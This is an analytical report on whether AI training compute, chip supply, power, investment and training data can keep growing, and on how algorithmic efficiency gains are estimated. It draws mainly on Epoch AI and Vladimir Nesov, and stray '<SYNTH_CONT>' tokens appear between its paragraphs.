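Developers may not choose run lengths this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, written in 2023 under Epoch AI's own mentorship, tested the model on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which is consistent with most of the limits. But the average run used chips that were two and a half years old, giving up about half the performance per dollar then available, and longer runs consistently got more computation per dollar. Neither should have been true if developers had been choosing the best length. New chips also arrive every year or two, not continuously, so delaying a run by a month usually gains nothing, and developers can reuse the chips they buy for one run in the next.

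Nine months is better treated as a rough guess than as a hard limit on the length of training runs. Still, runs can't keep getting longer at the current rate for very long. If they kept lengthening 1.4× per year, they would take almost three years by May 2031, and a developer would be releasing a model designed in 2028.

GPT-6 Astra's training run doesn't seem to have come near the limit on length. It took around three and a half months if OpenAI used Blackwell chips, while the trend implies more than seven months for the end of 2026. This is one model, and the estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that runs could still get somewhat longer.

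If training runs stopped getting longer, developers could keep compute growing 5× per year only by increasing the number of chips per run faster. With chip speed rising 1.41× per year, the number of chips would have to grow about 3.5× per year instead of 2.5×.

### One run and the world's chips

Analysts count mixed fleets of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, total capacity has grown about 3.3× per year since 2022. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5× per year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when Nvidia began selling the H100 in volume.

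The 3.3× rate can't continue if additions keep growing at 2.5×. Because each year's additions are much larger than those of earlier years, the total's growth rate moves towards that of the additions. The total roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If additions were 2.5 times as large in 2026, the total would reach 53 million, a rise of 2.7×. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6× over the past year, so the slowdown seems to be roughly in line with this calculation.

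Additions may be slowing further, though Epoch AI found that the evidence was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its new Rubin chips when Epoch AI made the estimate. But Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

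A training run that grows 5× per year while capacity grows 2.5× doubles its share of the world's chips every year. If the starting share is f, the run grows by a factor r and capacity by a factor s, the share reaches some level F after

t = log(F/f) / log(r/s)

The starting share is tiny. At 40% utilisation, about 50 million H100-equivalents could perform 6.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. GPT-6 Astra used about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 0.16% of that, and a run on the 5× line from Grok 4 would have used 0.5%. The table also includes a 5% starting share for comparison.

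| Starting share | Years to reach 10%, capacity growing 2.5× | Years to reach 100%, capacity growing 2.5× | Years to reach 100%, capacity growing 3.3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 6.0 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| 0.5% | 4.3 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 4.3 | 7.2 |

The number of chips in the world therefore doesn't force the trend to slow before 2030. But nobody can train on all of them, and the companies that train models will reach their limit much sooner.

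Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. Together they had 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that were probably installed and running. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17× in two years, or slightly more than 4× per year.

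Epoch AI illustrated this limit using only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two started with 20% of world compute and grew 4× per year while the world total grew 3×, they would have about 80% within five years. If the world total grew 2.5× per year, they would reach that share in three. If all five developers grew 4× per year, they would need every AI chip in the world by early 2028. Other companies have long-term contracts for many of those chips, so the five won't get them all. Either their growth has to slow towards the industry's rate before then, or the industry has to grow faster.

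Individual training runs could grow faster than developers' research compute for a while longer by taking a larger share of it. If OpenAI's research compute grew 2.5× per year and its largest run grew 5×, the run's share would rise from about a tenth, as in 2024, to all of it in 3.3 years. OpenAI would presumably stop increasing the share well before then to leave compute for experiments.

### Post-training catches up

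Post-training compute followed the same pattern on a much shorter timescale. It started at about 1% of the compute used for initial training. Once developers had learned to train reasoning models, it grew 10× every four months, or 1,000× per year, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI.

Suppose initial training stays at 100 units and post-training starts at 1.

| Months | Post-training | Total | Growth of total over four months |
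|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 1.09× |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 1.8× |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5× |

If post-training starts at 1% of a developer's compute and the rest stays fixed, the first tenfold increase in post-training compute raises the total by only 9%. The third raises the total to 5.5 times what it was just before that increase. Once post-training is most of the total, it can't grow faster than the total for long, and the total depends on chips and money.

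Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the fast growth in post-training compute could not last much more than a year. Its example was a model with $2 million of post-training in 2024. If compute had grown 10× every four months since then, post-training would now cost about $11 trillion at constant prices.

### Power and the largest sites

Most developers prefer to train in one place because chips in a single data centre can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3× per year). The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months (2.3× per year), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that computing power per watt has grown about 1.4× per year.

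Longer training runs have slowed the growth in power demand. If compute grows 5× per year and runs lengthen 1.4×, the chips need to work only 3.6× faster, and with 1.4× better efficiency they draw 2.5× more power. When runs stop lengthening, power has to grow 3.5× per year to keep compute growing at the same rate. The record for power at a single site has grown much more slowly than that, so developers would have to spread runs over several sites or accept slower growth in compute.

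Existing hardware leaves considerable room for larger training runs. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a run of 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. That is the size that 5× growth from Grok 4 predicted for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra fell short of it, even though one site had enough chips. OpenAI may not have had such a site available, or may have had better uses for the compute.

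Growth looks more constrained over the next few years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. At the recent pace, two more doublings from Colossus 2 would take fourteen months and give 6 million. Another site could still beat Hyperion, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so most sites that will hold the record in 2028 should already be planned or under construction.

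Epoch AI and the US-based Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest individual training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. The upper end is about three times the 5 gigawatts of capacity that they estimated all AI data centres in the United States had at the time of the projection. If the record for power draw keeps doubling every ten months from about one gigawatt, it will reach 12 gigawatts in three years, so the projection roughly assumes that the present pace continues.

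### Longer lead times

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Edelman and his colleague Anson Ho expect growth to slow because bigger projects take longer. Investors don't know how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and they would lose a lot of money if they guessed wrong. So they increase compute perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns before paying for the next increase. Edelman and Ho estimate how long a developer waits at each scale of investment.

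| What the developer has to do | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

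Each tenfold increase adds about a year. OpenAI had around $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and that stock was growing 2.2× per year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Edelman and Ho's adjustment moves the date to about 2035.

The five-year delay is larger than the rule seems to imply. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so a single wait at the end would add less than two years. The rest comes from letting the delays accumulate from one step to the next, which makes the result sensitive to the assumed wait. Edelman and Ho concede that the wait could increase by four months per tenfold step, and in that passage their own figure is eight months, not a year. Their claim covers only a developer's total compute, and they thought training runs could keep growing 5× for another year or two by taking a larger share of it.

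Events since then have mostly contradicted the prediction of an early slowdown. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute spending has grown 4× per year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If OpenAI's compute stock had grown 3× per year since mid-2025, it would be on course to reach $1 trillion in 2029, earlier than even the simple extrapolation implies.

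Investors have also waited less than Edelman and Ho assumed. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue grew sharply. Investors lent $15.2 billion for five data centres before construction began. They do seem to want some protection. The lenders for the chips release their money in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives, but the stages span little more than a year and don't depend on what the chips earn.

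The waits are real. Epoch AI's current figure of 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale site agrees well with the table, and a shortage of memory chips is now delaying the whole industry. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that all three major suppliers are effectively sold out and the shortage will probably continue through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.

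High-bandwidth memory is a harder limit than processors because AI already uses almost all of it. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. AI companies can outbid phone makers for the other 88%. If computing power grew 2.5× per year and better designs contributed 1.4×, processor production for AI would have to grow 1.8× per year and would use all of the 2025 processor capacity by around 2029. Further growth would then depend on new factories, which take four to five years to build.

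### A slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov reaches a similar conclusion from cost alone. Nesov compares the largest training systems at two-year intervals. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022, leading developers used about 100,000 H100s in 2024, and the Abilene site in Texas was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells in 2026. That is a 160-fold rise in computing speed over four years, or 3.55× per year.

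The 2024 systems cost $4–5 billion and Abilene $22–28 billion, so costs grew about 2.35× per year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov finds the 2028 cost barely plausible and the 2030 cost implausible unless AI has become enormously profitable by then. If spending stops rising, the speed of training systems will grow only 1.4× per year, through better price-performance. Speed would rise about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

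Readers objected that chip makers would have to cut their profit margins if spending stopped growing. Nesov put the avoidable margin at no more than about 60% of a system's cost. Removing it would make compute 2.5 times cheaper, equivalent to less than three years of growth at 1.4× per year. One reader preferred to multiply chip performance, chip production and the share of chips used in one run, and expected compute to grow about 1.56× per year after the slowdown. Over 20 years, that would give nine times as much compute as growth at 1.4×.

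Growth would also slow gradually, rather than fall straight to 1.4×, for a developer that keeps its old chips and can link them to new ones. If the developer's additions have been growing 2.5× per year, about 60% of its stock of compute is less than a year old. If spending then stayed flat and price-performance rose 1.49× per year, the stock would still grow about 1.9× in the first year, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third.

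Nesov's path has been about right for the hardware so far. Abilene at full size would be equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, and the largest site in late 2026 is somewhat bigger. Training runs have been smaller than the hardware allows. Nesov thought the 2026 systems could train models with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the estimate for Astra. The path reaches a system equivalent to 15 million H100s in 2028, but Hyperion would have only a quarter of that in January. The slowdown may therefore start a little earlier than Nesov expected, at least for single sites.

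### Whether growth can last until 2030

Epoch AI's own reports have been more optimistic. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that training runs of around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Epoch AI expected power to become the limiting factor first, followed by chip production, and estimated that delays in passing signals through the hardware would not matter until at least 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A year later, *AI in 2030* again concluded that growth could continue in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy. It listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or power among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

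These are judgements about what is feasible, and someone would still have to pay for the run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 200 times Astra's compute. If training compute grows 5× per year from September 2026, it will reach that level around the start of 2030. At 3× per year, the rate between GPT-4 and Astra, it will take until the middle of 2031. A nine-month run of that size would need about 22 million H100-equivalents, or fifteen sites like Colossus 2.

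Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put that year's capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this would not meet demand. Hyperscaler spending has been growing about 1.7× per year, and price-performance 1.49× per year. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5× per year, which matches the growth rate of new capacity.

In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at five cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and the trend would depend on what lenders think of AI.

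Anthropic's loans suggest that lenders are willing to finance AI hardware but charge more when the risk is higher. Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips and profits from selling them, guaranteed most of the $34.5 billion that investors committed for the hardware. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion has no guarantee, is repaid last and pays 8.5%. Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, which seems right for sums of this size. The lenders and Broadcom hope to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion in upfront costs per gigawatt, this would cost about $760 billion, and nobody has yet tested whether the guarantors could back that much.

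Compute growth becomes harder to sustain once the leading developers have most of the world's compute and can expand only as fast as the industry. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. To keep compute growing 4× per year while price-performance improves 1.49× per year, spending would have to grow 2.7× per year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is between a sixth and a fifth of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI itself starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise it expects compute growth at the leading developers to slow within a few years, although better chips and the existing stock would keep their compute rising.

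## Whether training data can keep growing by a constant factor

Developers can add chips more easily than training text, because the amount of published text is limited. The training sets of language models have grown 2.4× to 3.7× per year, depending on the estimate, while the supply of public text probably grows by 10% a year at most.

### How fast training sets have grown

Dataset size normally counts each example once, no matter how many times the model trains on it, as Our World in Data (2026) explains. The D in the compute formula counts every token the model processes, including repeats. A model that trains on the same 10 trillion tokens three times has a dataset size of 10 trillion tokens and a D of 30 trillion.

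*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised in 2024) gives the estimate with the clearest method. It fits a line to the logarithm of dataset size for about 80 large language models from papers published between 2010 and 2024. Dataset size grew by 2.4× per year (0.38 orders of magnitude), with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 3.0×.

Other estimates are higher. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* cited a doubling time of eight months, or 2.8× per year. Our World in Data found that language datasets tripled each year from 2010 to October 2024, and Epoch AI now gives 3.7×, without an uncertainty interval. These figures all seem to come from Epoch AI's database, so they probably differ because they cover different models and dates. Over five years, datasets would grow 80-fold at 2.4× per year and 690-fold at 3.7×.

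The series has very few entries after mid-2025. The largest credible entry in Epoch AI's list, which ends in August 2025, is Alibaba's Qwen3 with 36 trillion tokens. The list also has 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day, so the larger figure is doubtful. Training data grew 2.5× per year from GPT-3's 374 billion tokens to Qwen3. The rate is 2.2× if measured from Google's mT5, which came five months after GPT-3 and used a trillion tokens.

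Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, but warns that recent data are incomplete because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. The recorded sizes can also be quite inaccurate, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* grades them on the same three-level accuracy scale as its compute estimates. For the leading models of 2026, outsiders have to infer the amount of data from compute.

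### Data and the square root of compute

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Training is "compute-optimal" when the split gives the best performance. DeepMind researchers concluded in 2022 that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. If k is the number of tokens per parameter, then P = D/k, and the formula C = 6 · P · D becomes

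D = √(k · C / 6)

With k fixed, data grows as the square root of compute, so compute growth of 5× per year implies data growth of √5, or about 2.2×, per year. That is 0.35 orders of magnitude per year, close to the 0.38 that Villalobos and colleagues measured.

The close match is partly a coincidence, because k has not stayed fixed. GPT-3 had about two tokens per parameter, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, four years later, had about 40. Compute rose 123-fold between them. At a fixed ratio, that would have increased the data 11-fold, but the dataset grew 43-fold. Most of the remaining factor of four came from the higher ratio, a change in training method that also counts as an efficiency gain. Developers sometimes deliberately train well above the optimal ratio, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues put Llama 3-70B at ten times the optimal ratio.

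A rising ratio of data to parameters (k) probably also helps explain Epoch AI's figure of 3.7× annual growth in training data. If k were fixed, data growth that fast would require compute to grow almost 14× per year. Even the 9.5× annual growth of language-model compute in its fastest period would increase data by only 3.1× per year.

The best ratio also depends on the model's design. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* cites experiments from 2025 in which a model that uses one parameter in eight needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that uses one in 32 needed six times as many. Multiplying the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for Llama 3 by these factors gives ratios of 120 and 240. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would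 then need 140 or 200 trillion tokens, compared with 58 trillion under the 2022 rule.

### The stock of public text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of web text by multiplying the number of pages by the average text per page. As a stand-in for the searchable web, they used Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion pages, with an interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, hold about 7,000 bytes of plain text on average, and a token takes about four bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. When they simulated the uncertainty in each input, the median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

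They then kept only the 10% to 40% of web text that filtering experiments suggested developers can use without hurting performance, and multiplied it by 3 to 5 because models can learn from several passes over the same text. The result is an "effective stock" of around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already includes repetition, so it should be compared with the number of tokens a model processes, and multiplying it by five for repeated passes would count them twice.

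The projection of demand for training data is the average of two others. One starts from datasets of about 10 trillion tokens and continues the trend of 2.4× growth per year, and the other derives dataset size from projected compute. The median date at which one training run would use the whole stock of data was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. If developers used five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the date moved to 2027.

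The 2022 version of the same work predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, half of it from curated sources such as books and papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections and that models could learn from repeated text. Raising the stock from 10 to 300 trillion tokens delays exhaustion by 3.9 years at 0.38 OOM per year, which almost exactly matches the change in the predicted date. Stanford HAI still cited the 2026 to 2032 range in its 2026 report, but noted that some leading researchers say good text has already run out.

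### Why a larger stock adds little time

The formula for when compute reaches a given level also gives the time until the text runs out. If a training run now processes D tokens, the effective stock is S and the growth factor is g, it becomes

t = log(S/D) / log g

The table uses a stock of 300 trillion tokens and three possible values for current use. Two are inferred from Astra's estimated compute in September 2026, at 20 and 120 tokens per parameter.

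| Starting point | Stock used up at 2.2× per year | At 2.5× | At 3.7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, April 2025: 36 trillion | End of 2027 | August 2027 | End of 2026 |
| Astra at 20 per parameter: 58 trillion | September 2028 | Mid-2028 | End of 2027 |
| Astra at 120 per parameter: 140 trillion | August 2027 | July 2027 | April 2027 |

All nine dates fall within two years of each other, although the growth factors and starting points differ a lot. The size of the data stock is less certain. If it is 100 trillion tokens, a sparse Astra's training data would already exceed it.

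Doubling the stock changes the formula to

log(2S/D) / log g = log(S/D) / log g + log 2 / log g

Doubling the stock of training data, whatever its size, delays a shortage by the time it takes data use to double. If data use grows 2.5× per year, that delay is nine months, and a tenfold larger stock would add 2.5 years. Private messages and closed social media platforms could bring the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also doubted that developers could use much of this additional data, for legal reasons and because competing companies hold it.

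New writing helps even less. If the stock grows 10% per year, the denominator becomes log(g/1.1), which moves the middle case about two and a half months later than mid-2028. A growing share of new web text is also AI-generated. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that AI had generated over half of newly published online content since January 2025.

### Repeating text and enlarging the model

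*Slowdown After 2028* describes experiments from 2023 in which training on the same text about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much new text. Further passes, up to 15, still helped somewhat. Repeating data can even work better than adding new data if the new data is poor. In one comparison, training twice on the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia gave better results than training once on the whole dataset.

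Those experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. One of Nesov's readers objected that much larger datasets may already explain the same facts many times in different words. If so, further passes over the data would help less at the scale of current models. This concern is plausible, and the 2023 experiments can't settle it.

A developer short of text can also add parameters while keeping the dataset fixed. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could provide the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before performance levels off. If compute grows 5× per year, that is just under three years of growth.

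In 2026 Nesov combined these two methods in estimates for future models, assuming that developers have 200 trillion distinct tokens, perhaps half of them text. If compute-optimal training requires f times that amount, Nesov assumes √f passes over the data and √f times as many active parameters. The total compute stays the same because the two factors multiply to f.

| Model year | Training compute (FLOP) | Ideal data (trillion tokens) | Shortfall | Passes over the data | Tokens processed (trillion) |
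|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 | None | 1 | 160 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 | 1.75× | 1.3 | 260 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 | 4.5× | 2.1 | 420 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 | 15× | 3.9 | 780 |

The 2028 and 2031 models use one parameter in 30 for each token, so they need more data than a less sparse model would. Nesov expected the 2028 model to have about 30 times the effective compute of the 2026 model without a data shortage, and guessed that the shortage would reduce this to about 20 times. That loss equals only three months of compute growth at 5× per year, so running short of text need not immediately stop progress.

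The shortage is worse by 2031, even though Nesov assumes compute will grow only 2.2× per year after 2028. If compute grew 5× per year from 2026 instead, the ideal dataset for 2031 would be about 13,000 trillion tokens, more than 60 times the assumed supply. Developers would need eight passes over the data and a model eight times larger than optimal.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed 200 trillion tokens. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much data they hold, and they may have collected a lot of code from their users. The equal split is also based on a loose reading of one recent paper.

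### Synthetic data

In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues considered training on synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the shortage, but the evidence they reviewed was mixed. Models that train repeatedly on the output of other models can lose the rarer features of human writing. Later experiments, which Stanford HAI reviewed in 2025, avoided this problem by adding synthetic text to real text instead of replacing it, although the extra text did not necessarily improve performance.

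Research from 2025 found clearer benefits from synthetic data. According to Stanford HAI, mixing it with real data can make initial training five to ten times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data alone. SynthLLM, a family of models trained entirely on synthetic data, performed well but trailed the leading models. Synthetic data has worked better in post-training, including for reasoning.

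Developers can also get more from the text they have. The makers of Olmo 3, an open model, removed duplicates and selected text for quality. Their models were competitive with leading ones on some tests despite being trained on substantially fewer tokens. A better dataset can therefore be smaller, and a chart of dataset sizes would show this improvement as a decline.

### Images, video and reinforcement learning

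Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video. Adding both to the searchable web's 510 trillion would make the raw stock about four times as large, enough for another year and a half at the measured growth rate. This assumes that developers can use images and video as readily as text. The totals also depend on the conversion rate, which is about 30 tokens per image or second of video. At 300 tokens per second, the same video would count as ten times as many tokens.

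Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on a fixed stock of data, because the model generates new training data by attempting problems. A program checks each answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from synthetic geometry problems. The method works best where a program can check answers with little computation, as in mathematics and coding.

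In 2025 it was unclear how much language models could learn this way. *Slowdown After 2028* cites experiments in which a trained model solved more problems than its base model when each had one attempt per problem, but the base model overtook it somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. However, the training runs lasted only 150 to 450 steps, and developers have since put far more compute into post-training, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

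Reinforcement learning also makes "dataset size" ambiguous. Suppose a developer has a million problems, the model attempts each one 100 times, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. The dataset could be a million problems, 100 million attempts or a trillion tokens. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the last two figures without adding any problems. Because the model generates every attempt, producing more of this data takes more compute, so data and compute can no longer count as separate inputs with separate growth rates.

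Extending the past trend of 2.5× per year from Nesov's 160 trillion tokens in 2026 gives about 16,000 trillion in 2031. The model Nesov projects for 2031 processes 780 trillion tokens by repeating 200 trillion distinct ones. Developers could still reach 16,000 trillion by counting generated attempts, but the trend originally measured human text, and most of the 2031 total would be model output.

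## Algorithmic efficiency: regressions over time and controlled experiments

Better training methods let developers get more performance from the same chips and text. Forecasters often treat this improvement as a second log-linear trend, with the compute needed for a given performance falling about threefold each year, and add its slope to that of training compute. This works only if methods would have improved at the same pace regardless of compute growth. Experiments from the past year suggest that much of the improvement happened because compute was growing.

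### Inferring efficiency from performance

The simplest way to infer efficiency is to write

Q = A · C

where C is training compute and Q is an index of performance, scaled so that it would rise in proportion to compute if methods never changed. Efficiency, A, is then Q/C, the part of performance that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the output growth left over after they have accounted for labour and capital. Any mistake about the effect of compute therefore ends up in A.

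The compute-equivalent gain is more specific because it compares two methods. It is the factor f(C) by which a new method cuts the compute an old one needs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues distinguish the function f from the multiplier, which is its value at a chosen amount of compute. If f rises with compute, the multiplier between the same two methods grows as developers train larger models, even if nobody invents anything new.

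Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance target. In an early and influential study, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained image-recognition networks and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a gain of 1.7× per year over seven years. But AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by then. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated how fast the required compute fell for several levels of accuracy. It halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.67 months for 88%. The last figure implies an absurd gain of about 250,000× per year, presumably because older methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute.

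### A regression on published language models

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results from 2012 to 2023 and used the models with enough information, about 231 in total. For each model, they had its loss on a standard collection of text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

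They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the number of parameters P and training tokens D, and let both inputs become more effective over time:

L = a / (P · e^(gt))^α + b / (D · e^(ht))^β

Here t is the publication date in years, and a, b, α, β, g and h are constants that the regression estimates. The formula assumes that each year has the same effect as multiplying the parameter count by one fixed factor and the data by another. Since compute is proportional to P · D, the rates g and h add, and efficiency doubles every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

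The preferred version of the formula gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), or growth of 2.7× per year (1.8× to 6.3×). Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and pooling the ten best gave a similar doubling time of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, the number others usually quote. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. No comparison in their dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000×, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enormous amounts of compute. Uncertainty in the doubling time also compounds. If efficiency doubles every eight months, it improves 22,000× in about nine and a half years. Over the same period, the ends of the 95% interval for the doubling time give gains of 250× and 42 million×.

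Physical compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, so the same extrapolation implies that effective compute grew 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to better algorithms. They couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms and better data, since either lets a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

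### Experiments on small models

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000× efficiency gain by training models themselves. They first posted their results in November 2025 and have since revised them.

The first set of experiments used ablation, changing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The test model was a Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters, about one fifty-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Moving a normalisation step from after each layer's main calculation to before it gave the largest saving, reducing the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, a newer rule for updating the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler rule. A better way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer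 activation function by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made little difference.

These savings don't multiply. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a saving of 21.7× for the full set of changes, including the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9× when they compared the complete models. For four later changes to the Transformer, the separate estimates multiply to 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. They suggest that modern components work better together, so removing one from a modern model does more damage than its absence did in an older model. The size of the shortfall depends on how the savings are measured. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 5.9× for the full set and 2.7× for the four later changes, which is closer to 3.55×.

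Some improvements were too hard to test on small models. Published estimates put the gain from sparse models at about 2×, from better data at 3× and from better tokenization at 1.6×. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives 76×, which is still 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the gains were larger at larger scales. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. From each loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the minimum that any model could reach on this text, and fitted a curve to the remainder:

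L − 1.9 = k · C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for 2017-style Transformers and 0.093 for modern ones. Remaining loss plotted against compute is a straight line for each architecture when both axes are logarithmic. The two Transformer lines are nearly parallel, so later refinements save about the same share of compute at any scale. The LSTM line is shallower, and the gap between it and the Transformer lines widens as compute grows.

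The exponents determine how fast the gap widens. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067) to match a 2017-style Transformer trained with C FLOP. The gain is therefore proportional to

C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) = C^0.33

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

A second scale-dependent gain came from the 2022 discovery that developers had been training large models on too little data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published scaling laws, then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

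| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two gains that grow with compute make up 88% of the total. A 3,360× gain from 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.1× per year.

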